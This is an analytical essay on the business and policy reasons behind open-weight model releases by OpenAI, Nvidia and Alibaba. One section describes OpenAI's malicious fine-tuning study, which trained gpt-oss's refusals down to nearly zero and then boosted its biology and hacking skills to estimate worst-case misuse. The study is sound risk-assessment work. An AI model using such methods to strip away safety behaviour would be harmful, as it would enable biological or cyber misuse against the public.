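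DeepSeek's success probably led OpenAI to release an open-weight model. The Chinese company released its open-weight R1 model in January 2025, and at the end of that month Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" about open source. In February he asked followers on X whether they would prefer an open model at the level of o3-mini or one small enough for a phone. Digitimes reported that 53.9% chose the first, and noted that OpenAI publicly committed to an open model only after DeepSeek's emergence. Altman made that commitment on March 31, promising an open-weight reasoning model "in the coming months", according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025). OpenAI then missed a planned July release date while it ran more safety tests.

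VentureBeat (2025) asked why OpenAI would give away models that earned it nothing when its paid business was booming and ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. One reason is that some customers couldn't use the paid service. OpenAI worked with early partners, including the telecoms company Orange, the data company Snowflake and Sweden's national AI centre, AI Sweden, on uses such as running the models on their own premises for data security. A hospital or ministry that can't send its records to an outside server wouldn't have bought much API access, but it could run gpt-oss itself. Because OpenAI made the open models compatible with one of its paid interfaces, such a customer could later add paid models for less sensitive work.

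OpenAI also gave a political reason. It said that capable open models made in the United States would help extend "democratic AI rails", and Altman said he wanted the world to build on an open set of tools created in America. This reason matters more when the alternative is a good Chinese model, so it too depends partly on DeepSeek. *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) describes him still making the same contrast between democracies and authoritarian states in July 2026.

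These reasons fit together fairly well. DeepSeek best explains the timing, since customers with private data had existed for years. OpenAI could accept the downsides of releasing gpt-oss because its best models were more capable.

### The worst-case misuse test

How often a model refuses harmful requests is a poor guide to the danger of releasing its weights, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Developers had usually relied on this measure, but OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss-120b by fine-tuning the model for harmful uses before an attacker could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning.

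OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, using specialist questions and giving it a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using 264 practice hacking challenges.

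OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to assess dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the framework's "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both fields, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that stayed below o3 would be below High too.

In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower on the rest. In tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1-0528 with browsing. It was generally the most capable open-weight model in the comparison, which also included Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. But on most tests some existing open-weight model already came close to the released version of gpt-oss without browsing, so the team concluded that releasing gpt-oss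 would add only a little to biological risk.

Training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. Every version scored below o3, and no model, including o3, could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or dropping a promising approach too soon, which more hacking practice didn't fix. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts against a copy of a program on their own machine, but would have trouble doing so unnoticed on a live system.

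The comparison is biased in both directions. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do without gpt-oss. But they used little training data and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. One result also casts doubt on reducing biology data in training, a popular safeguard. OpenAI had roughly halved some of this data for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, for which it had made no such cut.

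Three independent groups of experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations. The test was much more serious than a refusal count. It was also more informative than Meta's statement that Muse Spark Open had met the company's internal thresholds, because OpenAI published the comparison along with its decision. But the test was only one factor in that decision, and OpenAI didn't promise to release every future model that passed.

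### How such a test limits later releases

The study considers two kinds of risk:

absolute risk = worst-case capability compared with a fixed danger level

marginal risk = worst-case capability − best capability already available in open weights

A developer that looks only at marginal risk can publish nearly anything as long as someone else has published something similar. Suppose the danger level is 100, the best open-weight model is at 88, and developers consider an increase of 4 points acceptable. Three successive releases would bring the open frontier to 100, though each added only 4 points. Wallace and colleagues warned about this kind of progression and said that developers should consider absolute risk as well.

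But an absolute limit stays fixed while models improve. OpenAI can sell a model above High if it adds safeguards, such as monitoring for misuse and cutting off accounts, but it can't apply these safeguards to weights on someone else's computer. When it published gpt-oss, OpenAI was already selling ChatGPT Agent, which launched in July 2025 and which it treated as High in biology. An absolute limit at High would have barred OpenAI from releasing the agent's weights.

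The distance has grown a lot since then. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could not publish such a model without abandoning the reasoning behind its 2025 decision.

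According to the 2025 study, even small open models could reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and releasing them safely would then probably require new methods, such as weights that resist harmful retraining. Other companies have since published far stronger models than gpt-oss, which lowers the marginal risk of any new OpenAI release. OpenAI therefore has more freedom than it had in 2025 under the marginal test, but less under the absolute test. It is unclear how it would weigh the two tests today.

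### No successor so far

There is little sign of a second gpt-oss. Lambert's October 2026 timeline of key open-weight models lists gpt-oss as OpenAI's only entry, followed by four Chinese releases. OpenAI's own list of releases from late September to early November 2026 includes several versions of GPT-6 and an image generator, but no open-weight model. OpenAI doesn't appear to have promised a successor, but this doesn't rule one out, since companies often say nothing about a model until it is ready.

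OpenAI still uses its old open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. In August 2026, it included measurements with the model in the first published results for Jalapeño, its own chip for running AI models. Open weights have a small side benefit for a company that builds hardware, because outsiders can run the same model on other chips and compare the results.

### What OpenAI says about open weights now

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made the sharpest criticism from inside the company in a post on X on July 17, 2026, just after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. He warned of "full AI communism", arguing that if free models are nearly as good as paid ones, companies that sell models earn less and investors have less reason to pay for the next round of data centres. Ball thought progress would slow as a result and the state would eventually have to provide AI as public infrastructure, an outcome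 he called dystopian.

Dellinger (2026) reported in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* that Ball believed the Chinese developers published weights because they were behind and few people would pay for a second-best Chinese model. Ball added that these developers liked how hard open-weight models are to govern. Yet he praised K3, didn't think distillation could explain its performance, and said he might be fine with open weights at that level of marginal risk.

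Dellinger wrote that Ball's real objection seemed to be the damage to OpenAI's revenue, and David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Sacks isn't neutral, since he has long opposed AI regulation and reportedly holds hundreds of stakes in companies with ties to AI. But Ball had made such criticism easier by explaining how Washington could scare regulated businesses away from Chinese models just by warning of possible backdoors.

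Ball may be right whatever his motive. Meta's record supports his claim that companies open their models when they are behind. The investment argument is weaker, because companies that sell products used alongside AI models, such as Amazon, have a reason to keep paying for training. It better describes the danger to OpenAI, which depends much more on selling models.

A week after Ball's post, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight AI prematurely. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the most important absentees. Altman said he was "glad to see" the support for open models, and the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported that he wanted the United States to win in both open and proprietary AI. IT之家's *OpenAI加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至35家*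 (2026) reported that OpenAI had joined by the next day and that the number of signatories had risen to 35.

OpenAI's signature on the letter clashes with the tone of Ball's post but not necessarily with its content, since Ball hadn't called K3 too dangerous to publish. Signing also required very little of OpenAI, because signatories ask the government to leave open-weight developers alone but don't have to release a model themselves.

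### A single release or a policy?

So far gpt-oss looks like a single release. In the sixteen months since August 2025, OpenAI has brought out several generations of paid models. If it had decided to keep a good open-weight model available at all times, it would have replaced gpt-oss by now. Its public support for open weights is probably sincere to a degree, but it hasn't led to another release.

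The strategy behind gpt-oss could still return, because it loses the company little revenue. A company with a strong flagship can give away a model that most of its paying customers would find too weak, and gain goodwill and users it couldn't otherwise reach. It may also take business from rivals that sell models at the lower level, as Altman hoped in 2022. But this works only while people want the free model, and other developers keep raising the standard it has to meet. To lead open-weight models today, OpenAI would have to beat Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is only 11 points behind GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index. A free model between those two would compete with the cheaper models that OpenAI sells, and might well fail an absolute safety limit.

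A small model for laptops or single servers would be easier for OpenAI to justify. Qwen3.8 27B scores less than half as high as K3.1 Pro, so OpenAI could probably release a better model of that size without giving away anything close to its flagship. If OpenAI releases a second gpt-oss, it will most likely be a small model like this, which wouldn't raise the open frontier.

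## Nvidia: free models to sell chips

Nvidia makes the chips on which most other companies train and run AI models. In the three months to October 25, 2026, it took in $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. OpenAI risks losing customers when it gives a model away, but Nvidia may gain some, since everyone who runs a free model needs chips.

### The theory of complements

The programmer Joel Spolsky described this strategy in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), on his blog Joel on Software. Cars and petrol are complements, so cheaper petrol sells more cars. A company therefore gains when many competitors sell interchangeable versions of a product that complements its own. Microsoft, for example, licensed its first PC operating system to any manufacturer that wanted it. Competition among them made PCs cheap, and Microsoft sold more copies of its system as PC sales grew. Netscape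 gave away its web browser to sell server software.

AI models and chips are complements too. Suppose a closed model charges $100 for a task, of which $40 pays for computing and $60 is the model margin, the amount the model's owner adds on top. Suppose also that demand is proportional to the price raised to the power −1.5. If someone publishes an equally good model for free and hosting companies compete to run it, the price falls by a factor of 2.5, to $40. Demand and computing revenue then both grow by a factor of 2.5^1.5, or about 4. If customers care less about price and the exponent is −0.5, they grow by a factor of only 2.5^0.5, or about 1.6.

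| | Before | After, exponent −1.5 | After, exponent −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a task | $100 | $40 | $40 |
| Tasks bought, for each one before | 1 | 3.95 | 1.58 |
| Computing revenue | $40 | $158 | $63 |
| Model margin | $60 | $0 | $0 |

Computing revenue rises in both cases, even though customers in the last column spend less in total than they did before. For the chip seller to come out ahead, its extra profit has to exceed the cost of training the model:

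s × m × R × (2.5^e − 1) > T

Here R is the computing revenue from these tasks before the release, s is the share of R spent on the seller's chips, m is the seller's profit margin on them, e is the size of the exponent (1.5 or 0.5) and T is the cost of training. If s is half, m is 75% (close to Nvidia's own margin) and T is $1 billion, the release pays for itself when R is at least about $0.9 billion with an e of 1.5, or $4.6 billion with an e of 0.5.

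The example assumes that chip makers and data centres can meet the extra demand. Nvidia has warned investors that shortages of data centres, energy or capital could limit its revenue. In a shortage, cheaper models mostly push up the price of whatever is scarce. Spolsky joked that babysitters double their rates when a small town's best restaurant has a two-for-one offer on Valentine's Day. Nvidia would gain in the same way if chips were scarce, but if electricity were scarcer, power companies could take much of the benefit.

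Spolsky also thought that hardware companies would find it very hard to turn software into a commodity. People stick with the office programs they know even when a rival is free, and a hit video game has no real substitute. AI models are probably easier to swap than office programs, since services such as OpenRouter can send the same request to many of them. But the comparison with games is still a good one, because a free model removes the margin only on tasks that it does about as well as the closed model.

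### What Nvidia publishes

Nvidia's main family of open language models is Nemotron. In December 2025, the company announced the third generation, in Nano, Super and Ultra sizes, together with datasets and software for training (Nvidia, 2025).

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | Nemotron 3 Super | 128 billion |
| June 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion |
| By August 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 30 billion |
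| By October 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 74 billion |
| Mid-December 2026 (planned) | Nemotron 3.5 Decision | 8 billion |
| Early 2027 (planned) | Nemotron 4 Super | not announced |

Ultra uses 55 billion of its weights for each token. Nvidia (2026) released it on June 4 with training data and recipes, under the Linux Foundation's permissive OpenMDW licence. *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* adds that Nvidia published its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards, and ranks Ultra among the most open models from any developer. Nvidia withholds some of the training data, but it doesn't seem to sell a stronger closed Nemotron, so it holds back much less than Meta or OpenAI.

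The theory of complements can explain why Nvidia releases training data as well as weights. Nvidia also sells chips for training, and a company that gets good data for free is more likely to train or adapt its own model. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that leading Japanese companies and research institutions were building specialised models with Nemotron, alongside a national AI infrastructure project that it had launched with Japan's government. Projects like these need chips regardless of how Nemotron compares with the best closed models.

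According to Digital Applied's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the model scored 48 on Artificial Analysis' index in June, more than any other American open-weight model but six points below Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. It was also several times faster than Kimi K2.6. Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), claims that Ultra's base model is significantly more accurate than those of DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and others. This comparison is weak evidence of Ultra's rank, because DeepSeek and Moonshot had both released newer models by then.

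Ultra has since fallen behind. Muse Spark Open led the American open-weight models in October with only 39 on a later version of the index, so Ultra must have scored lower on the same tests. No Nvidia model is among the twelve leading open-weight entries on the Progress Index. If Nvidia stopped publishing, the open frontier wouldn't fall, but people who train models from its data and recipes would lose resources that few other large developers provide.

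Nvidia comes close to stating the complement motive in its fiscal 2026 annual report, which describes its faster open-model releases as "in support of market development". It has other reasons too. Kari Briski, who is in charge of Nvidia's open models and software, told WIRED that the company uses the models to test its own systems, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. Testing doesn't require releasing the weights, so it helps explain why Nvidia trains models but not why it gives them away. IT之家's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026) reports that Briski has also called open models crucial to American leadership.

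### The $26 billion

The Decoder also reported, citing a financial filing, that Nvidia would spend $26 billion over five years on open models. It wrote that executives had confirmed the plans to WIRED. Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* supports a weaker claim. It lists $27.0 billion in multi-year cloud service agreements, up from $26.0 billion a quarter earlier, for research and development in general.

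AI Productivity's *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* traces the reported sum to these agreements, despite its headline. The agreements had doubled from $12.6 billion in three months. They run until fiscal 2031 and also support DGX Cloud, Nvidia's computing service for customers. So Nvidia is spending the money to rent computers that it can use for chip design, robotics or any other research. The executives may well have confirmed an ambitious plan for open models, but the $26 billion isn't a budget for it, and Nvidia doesn't seem to have published one.

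Nvidia could afford the full amount anyway. The agreements cost at most $6 billion a year. At a gross margin of 74.8%, Nvidia would earn that back with about $8 billion in extra sales, less than 2% of its annual data-centre revenue at the latest quarter's rate. Nvidia spent $6.3 billion on research and development in the quarter to April 2026, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter to October. Cost is therefore unlikely to make Nvidia stop, though it might stop a start-up.

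On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced a deal to buy the model-sharing site Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Nvidia gains from any popular open model that people run on its chips, whoever trained it, so the purchase fits its business. The deal would also give Nvidia control of a site whose support rival chip makers need. Huang, who was then Nvidia's chief executive and had co-written July's open letter defending open weights, promised that the site would keep supporting other companies' chips and wouldn't require Nvidia's.

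Developers have to trust Nvidia to keep that promise, and Jensen Huang, who made it, has left. Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* that he resigned on November 12 over matters unrelated to the deal. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, is in charge until the board finds a successor. Nvidia could keep to the promise's wording and still favour its own chips, for example by making them the default or supporting new models on them first.

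### Closed laboratories are customers too

Companies that sell closed models, and the cloud providers that host them, buy huge numbers of Nvidia chips. Keegan, a reporter at Sherwood News, pointed out that building large frontier models could put Nvidia in direct competition with some of its biggest customers. Nvidia has also invested in these customers. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reported that Nvidia spent over $70 billion in fiscal 2026 on shares of partners and customers, and that critics objected to the circular deals in which it invests in buyers such as OpenAI.

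The worked example left out that closed laboratories spend much of their margin on computing to train the next model. Suppose $30 of the $60 margin goes on training. For each task sold before the free release, total spending on computing was then $70. After the release, it rises to $158 if the exponent is −1.5, so the chip seller still gains. If the exponent is −0.5, it falls to $63 and the chip seller loses. Spending is unchanged at an exponent of about −0.6. Dean Ball's warning that free models would reduce investment in data centres therefore applies to Nvidia too, but only if demand responds weakly to price. The real exponent is hard to know and probably differs between, say, writing software and drafting letters.

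Nvidia also relies on a small number of buyers. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) cites Nvidia's annual report, in which one direct customer accounted for 22% of fiscal 2026 revenue and another for 14%. These may be manufacturers that build servers for someone else, so the figures don't show how much any one laboratory buys. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports sales by type of buyer. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to October, about 70% more than a year earlier. Smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier.

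The largest buyers also design their own chips. Google trains Gemini on its own chips, Amazon runs the fast mode of Ergo on Amazon chips, and OpenAI has published results for its chip, Jalapeño. If a few closed models did most of the world's AI work, their owners could gradually move that work off Nvidia's hardware. A bank or small cloud company that runs an open-weight model is unlikely to design a chip and will probably buy whichever one has the best software support. Nvidia therefore has a reason to support open models even if they add little to total demand, because they would help protect its market share.

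The strategy only works if open models run best on Nvidia's chips. Spolsky mocked the computer maker Sun for promoting Java, which let programs run on any machine and so made Sun's own computers easier to replace. Nvidia distributes some Nemotron models in NVFP4, a compressed number format designed for its own chips, but the licence lets anyone convert them to other formats. Unsloth AI's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF* is a version of Bolt in another format, with instructions for running it on a Mac.

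### Waiting for someone else to pay

AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei also sell chips or rent them out. A free model can help all of them, but each would prefer that another company pay for it. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and creates $10 billion of extra profit for chip sellers. A company with 80% of the market would get $8 billion and should pay for the model even if no one else contributes. A company with 10% would get $1 billion and should wait for another company to pay. Nvidia's size makes it the obvious company to pay. If it lost much of the market to its customers' own chips, it would have less reason to do so.

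Nvidia can wait too, because Chinese developers already publish better models than Nemotron. Suppose their free models have cut the price of the $100 task to $45, and a free model from Nvidia would cut it to $40. With the exponent of −1.5, Nvidia's release would raise demand by 19%, compared with almost 300% if no other free model existed. Alibaba, which rents out cloud computing, has a similar reason to pay for free models.

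Chinese models don't reach some buyers. Lambert found that many users choose a Western model over an equally good Chinese one, and some American companies and government agencies avoid Chinese models altogether. Nvidia also can't count on Chinese developers to keep tuning their models for its chips. In its forecast for the current quarter, Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China. A Chinese model that ran best on Huawei's hardware would complement Huawei's chips much more than Nvidia's.

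In 2026 Nvidia formed the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that help develop its models. The members it announced included the image-model developer Black Forest Labs and the coding company Cursor, which promised to provide performance requirements and evaluation data. IT之家 lists Mistral, Perplexity, Databricks and CrowdStrike among the partners on Nemotron 4, and says two more security firms joined recently. These companies bring knowledge of real users, which Nvidia partly lacks. But according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Nemotron Coalition of AI labs to boost frontier models*, members "may contribute" data, research and experts while they continue to develop their own models. That wording doesn't commit any member to a sum of money, and none of the named partners is a rival chip maker. The coalition probably improves Nemotron but does little to share its cost.

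### A frontier model or a good enough one

Nvidia has shown some ambition to lead. In August 2026, Reuters' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, whose sources on the project said Nvidia wanted Nemotron 4 to challenge the world's best open models. With a trillion weights, it would be nearly twice the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra but only about a third of the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

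Nvidia's announcement on December 1 was more modest. Nvidia said the first model, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027 with "frontier accuracy", but mainly advertised its speed, which it put at five times that of comparable models. Ultra, for harder tasks, will follow, but Nvidia gave no date.

A chip seller has a less obvious reason to make its free models fast than to make them free. If a faster model cuts the computing cost of the $40 task to $8, an exponent of −1.5 means that demand grows about elevenfold and computing revenue more than doubles. With −0.5, demand only slightly more than doubles and computing revenue falls by over half. Removing someone else's margin raises demand for chips at any exponent, but reducing the chips each task needs raises it only if the exponent is below −1. Nvidia may believe that demand for AI agents is that responsive. It may also reason that other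 developers will publish efficient models anyway, and prefer that the fastest ones run on Nvidia hardware.

A free Nvidia model that matched the best closed models would remove the profit margin on the most valuable tasks, where weaker models can't compete. If customers respond strongly to price, this would raise demand for chips the most, and Nvidia could pay for it. But it would also do the most harm to OpenAI's and Anthropic's businesses, giving them and their cloud partners another reason to switch to other chips. A fast model that handles routine work well is less of a threat to these large customers and still helps Nvidia sell chips to everyone else.

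Nvidia will therefore probably keep aiming for the best American open-weight model, or close to it, and publish more of its data and methods than its competitors do. Nemotron 4 Ultra might become the best open-weight model overall if it is as good as the August report suggested, but it would have to beat K3.1 Pro's 46 points, or any higher score that Moonshot or others reach by then. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, Nvidia would have more reason to build such a model, since it could no longer rely on them to keep models cheap.

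## Alibaba: Qwen and the cloud business

Alibaba is a Chinese e-commerce company that earns more than a fifth of its revenue from renting out cloud computing. Like Nvidia, it can profit from the computing that free models need, but only when people run them on Alibaba Cloud, whereas Nvidia sells chips to most hosting companies. Alibaba also sells access to closed models, as OpenAI does, so a very good free model could take customers away from it. It has mostly handled this by giving away small Qwen models and selling access to the largest ones.

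### Which Qwen models Alibaba has opened

Alibaba calls its flagships "Max" and a cheaper paid tier "Plus". The names of open models usually give their size. Qwen4-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Most dates below for open models come from Qwen's own list on GitHub.

| Date | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | closed |
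| April 2025 | Qwen3, up to 235 billion weights | open, Apache 2.0 |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Next, 80 billion | open, Apache 2.0 |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | closed |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | open, Apache 2.0 |
| February to March 2026 | Qwen3.5, seven sizes from 0.8 to 122 billion | open, Apache 2.0 |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6, 35 and 27 billion | open, Apache 2.0 |
| By June 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.7-Plus | closed |
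| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max, 2.4 trillion | open in a reduced version, custom licence |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8 27B | open, Apache 2.0 |
| September 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | closed update |
| By October 2026 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | open, stricter custom licence |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max, 2.4 trillion | closed |
| December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | open, Apache 2.0 |

Alibaba sold its Max models only as a service from the first one, in January 2025. In February 2025 it announced on X that it would open Qwen2.5-Max, but it never did. Yet later accounts differ on when Alibaba started to withhold its best models. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* dates the practice to late 2025. In June 2026, *Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus supports text, video and imagery inputs at low cost* called another closed release a big departure from Alibaba's strategy.

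The change probably seemed sudden because Alibaba had been giving away models about as good as some of those it sold. Qwen3.5-Plus, for instance, is a hosted version of the open 397-billion-weight model, so its customers were paying for convenience. It scored 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)*, and an open-weight Alibaba model from the same month scored 148. After that, Alibaba released the weights of only two small models from the 3.6 generation, and Qwen's list includes none from 3.7. After February 16, the next large Qwen model available to download came out on August 12.

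### The one open flagship

Alibaba put Qwen3.8-Max on sale through its API on August 3 and promised to release the weights the following week (Alibaba, 2026), which it did. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba had previewed the model in Shanghai days after Moonshot made Kimi K3 available, and other Chinese developers had been taking turns holding the open-weight lead while Alibaba kept its best models closed. Competition for standing among developers is therefore a likely reason for the release, though Alibaba may have planned it earlier.

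The downloadable version is less useful than the one Alibaba sells. It handles only text, while the paid version also accepts images and video. Qwen's model card says that users can't switch off its reasoning, which makes simple requests slower, and that the million-token context and built-in tools come as standard only with the paid service. On September 2 Alibaba updated the paid version, improving how it reads charts and documents, among other changes. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Max-0902 for coding, agents and vision* (2026) pointed out that no new weights came with the update, so the downloadable version was out of date after three weeks.

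Alibaba didn't reduce Qwen3.8 27B in this way. Its weights support image and video input, and its licence is plain Apache 2.0. The small model competes much less with the paid flagship.

The licences follow the same division. Qwen3.8-Max's licence resembles MIT, with two conditions for large businesses. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. A company that hosts the model for others, or sells an AI assistant for coding or office work, needs a separate agreement if its revenue exceeds $50 million over twelve months. Lambert's October list of licences put Qwen under Apache 2.0, which was correct for the small models but not for Qwen3.8-Max.

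Alibaba went further with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Its licence, the Qwen Community License 1.0, keeps the naming rule but drops the $50 million threshold, so even a start-up with ten customers now needs Alibaba's permission to host the model. A company whose affiliate runs a hosting business also needs permission, even to use the model in some other commercial product. Internal use is exempt, as are services that only pass requests on to another host. The licence lists Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples of the assistants it covers. Alibaba is clearly trying to keep other companies from using its free models to compete with the products it sells.

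### From a free download to a cloud bill

Alibaba can earn money from a free model in several steps. A programmer downloads a small Qwen model and builds a tool around it. The programmer's employer then wants to offer the tool to thousands of people, which takes more computers, someone to keep them running and perhaps a stronger model. If it already uses Qwen, Alibaba Cloud is an obvious place to buy these things. As a rough formula:

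cloud profit from open releases = companies that adopt Qwen × share that rent computing for it × share that choose Alibaba Cloud × profit from each

Suppose 100,000 companies adopt Qwen and 10% of them rent computing to run it. Alibaba gains 2,000 customers if a fifth of those renters choose its cloud, but only 500 if a twentieth do. Free releases are effective marketing at the higher share but may waste money at the lower one.

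eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Alibaba counted more than 460 Qwen models, 3 billion downloads and over 300,000 models that others had derived from them. These are Alibaba's own totals, and one company can download a model many times, but they still suggest that Qwen is very popular. Alibaba calls it the most downloaded open-source model family in the world.

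The cloud business has also grown quickly. Its revenue was up 34% on the year before in the quarter to September 2025, according to MarketBeat (2025), and 45% in the quarter to June 2026, as Alibaba (2026) reported. In the quarter to September 2026 it grew by 53%. Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* adds that revenue from outside customers rose 64%, which Alibaba credited largely to AI products. (The last two figures include T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, so they aren't strictly comparable with the first.)

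This growth doesn't show that free downloads bring in customers. AI products earned 17.9 billion yuan, or about $2.7 billion, in the September quarter. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that some of the demand came from AI laboratories that train and run models on Alibaba's computers, which they can do without using Qwen. The rest came from industries such as cars, finance and biotechnology. Some of those customers surely use Qwen, but Alibaba's published figures don't separate them from customers who only need chips, or show how many started with a free download.

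The people who download Qwen may also be different from the people who pay Alibaba. Its downloads come from all over the world, but when Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described demand in November 2026, he named Chinese customers, including large state-owned companies. A programmer in Berlin can run Qwen on Amazon's cloud, and under the Apache 2.0 license Amazon would owe Alibaba nothing. The evidence supports little more than Webster's (2026) claim in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Qwen users "might" send more business to Chinese clouds.

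eWeek is more confident. It describes Qwen3.8 27B as a way to attract customers who later outgrow it, move up to Qwen3.8-Max and then reach the $50 million threshold, at which point they must negotiate with Alibaba or use its API. But the threshold covers only hosting companies and sellers of coding or office assistants. A bank or carmaker that uses the model internally can grow as large as it likes without owing anything, and any company can switch to another developer's model.

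A further problem for this theory is that the models Alibaba gives away most freely are the ones users least need Alibaba's cloud to run. At one byte per weight, Qwen3.8 27B needs 27 gigabytes, or less when compressed, and runs on a good laptop. Qwen3.8-Max takes up 2.4 terabytes at the same precision, so nearly everyone who wants to use it must rent computers. Alibaba offers a cluster of T-Head chips for this, which can run models with more than two trillion weights.

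The new licences are the best sign that Alibaba also sees its free models losing it business to other clouds. According to Open Source For You, customers used to run open Qwen models on their own infrastructure for free, and Alibaba charged only for models on its own cloud. It then planned to take a share of revenue from big companies that host its models, at rates still under negotiation. If free models reliably led customers to Alibaba Cloud, the company would have less need to charge other clouds.

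### Reorganisation and pressure to earn

Alibaba changed its AI strategy several times in 2026. 王's *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (2026) reports that the company began the year by spending heavily to win users for the Qwen app. Towards the end of the first quarter, it set up a business group called ATH and began to focus on selling access to its models by the token. In the second quarter, it concentrated on a few profitable uses such as office work.

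In the same quarter, Alibaba merged its cloud group with T-Head and put its model laboratories, the Qwen app and QwenWork into a separate unit called AI Labs and Applications. Qwen's developers are now in the same unit as the people who sell Qwen products, and Alibaba publishes that unit's profit or loss. The cloud business, which stands to gain most from free models, reports its results separately.

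In the September quarter the cloud unit made an adjusted operating profit of 8.8 billion yuan, while AI Labs and Applications lost 10.5 billion, three times its loss a year earlier, on revenue of 4.4 billion. Alibaba attributed this to work on AI capabilities and the cost of running the Qwen app. Open releases probably account for little of the loss, since Alibaba would have to train models for its own products anyway. But managers of a unit losing this much have a strong reason to sell their best model instead of giving it away.

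Wu's public remarks mostly support selling Alibaba's flagship model. In March 2026 he argued that stronger models make all of Alibaba's cloud services more attractive, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. That is a reason to build good models, whether open or closed. On a call in November he told investors that an app is very easy to replace if its competitors run on the same model, and he doubted that an app could keep its users without a distinctive, stronger model of its own (每经网's *阿里巴巴吴泳铭* (2026)). He wasn't discussing open weights, but the point applies to them, because if Alibaba published its flagship, anyone could build a rival to QwenWork on it. His opening remarks on the call, transcribed in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026), covered cloud computing, chips, models and shopping, but didn't mention open weights.

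He kept a target of $100 billion in outside cloud revenue in 2030, with a margin above 20%, but lowered the forecast for next year's cloud growth from 50% to between 30% and 45% because new export controls had made chip supply uncertain. A shortage weakens the case for free models as marketing, since Alibaba may not be able to serve the customers they attract. Moonshot responded to its own shortage by letting other companies serve Kimi K3. Alibaba could do the same and charge them for it, as its Qwen3.8-Max licence allows, so a lack of chips doesn't by itself explain a return to closed flagships.

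### Qwen4: a closed flagship and an open small model

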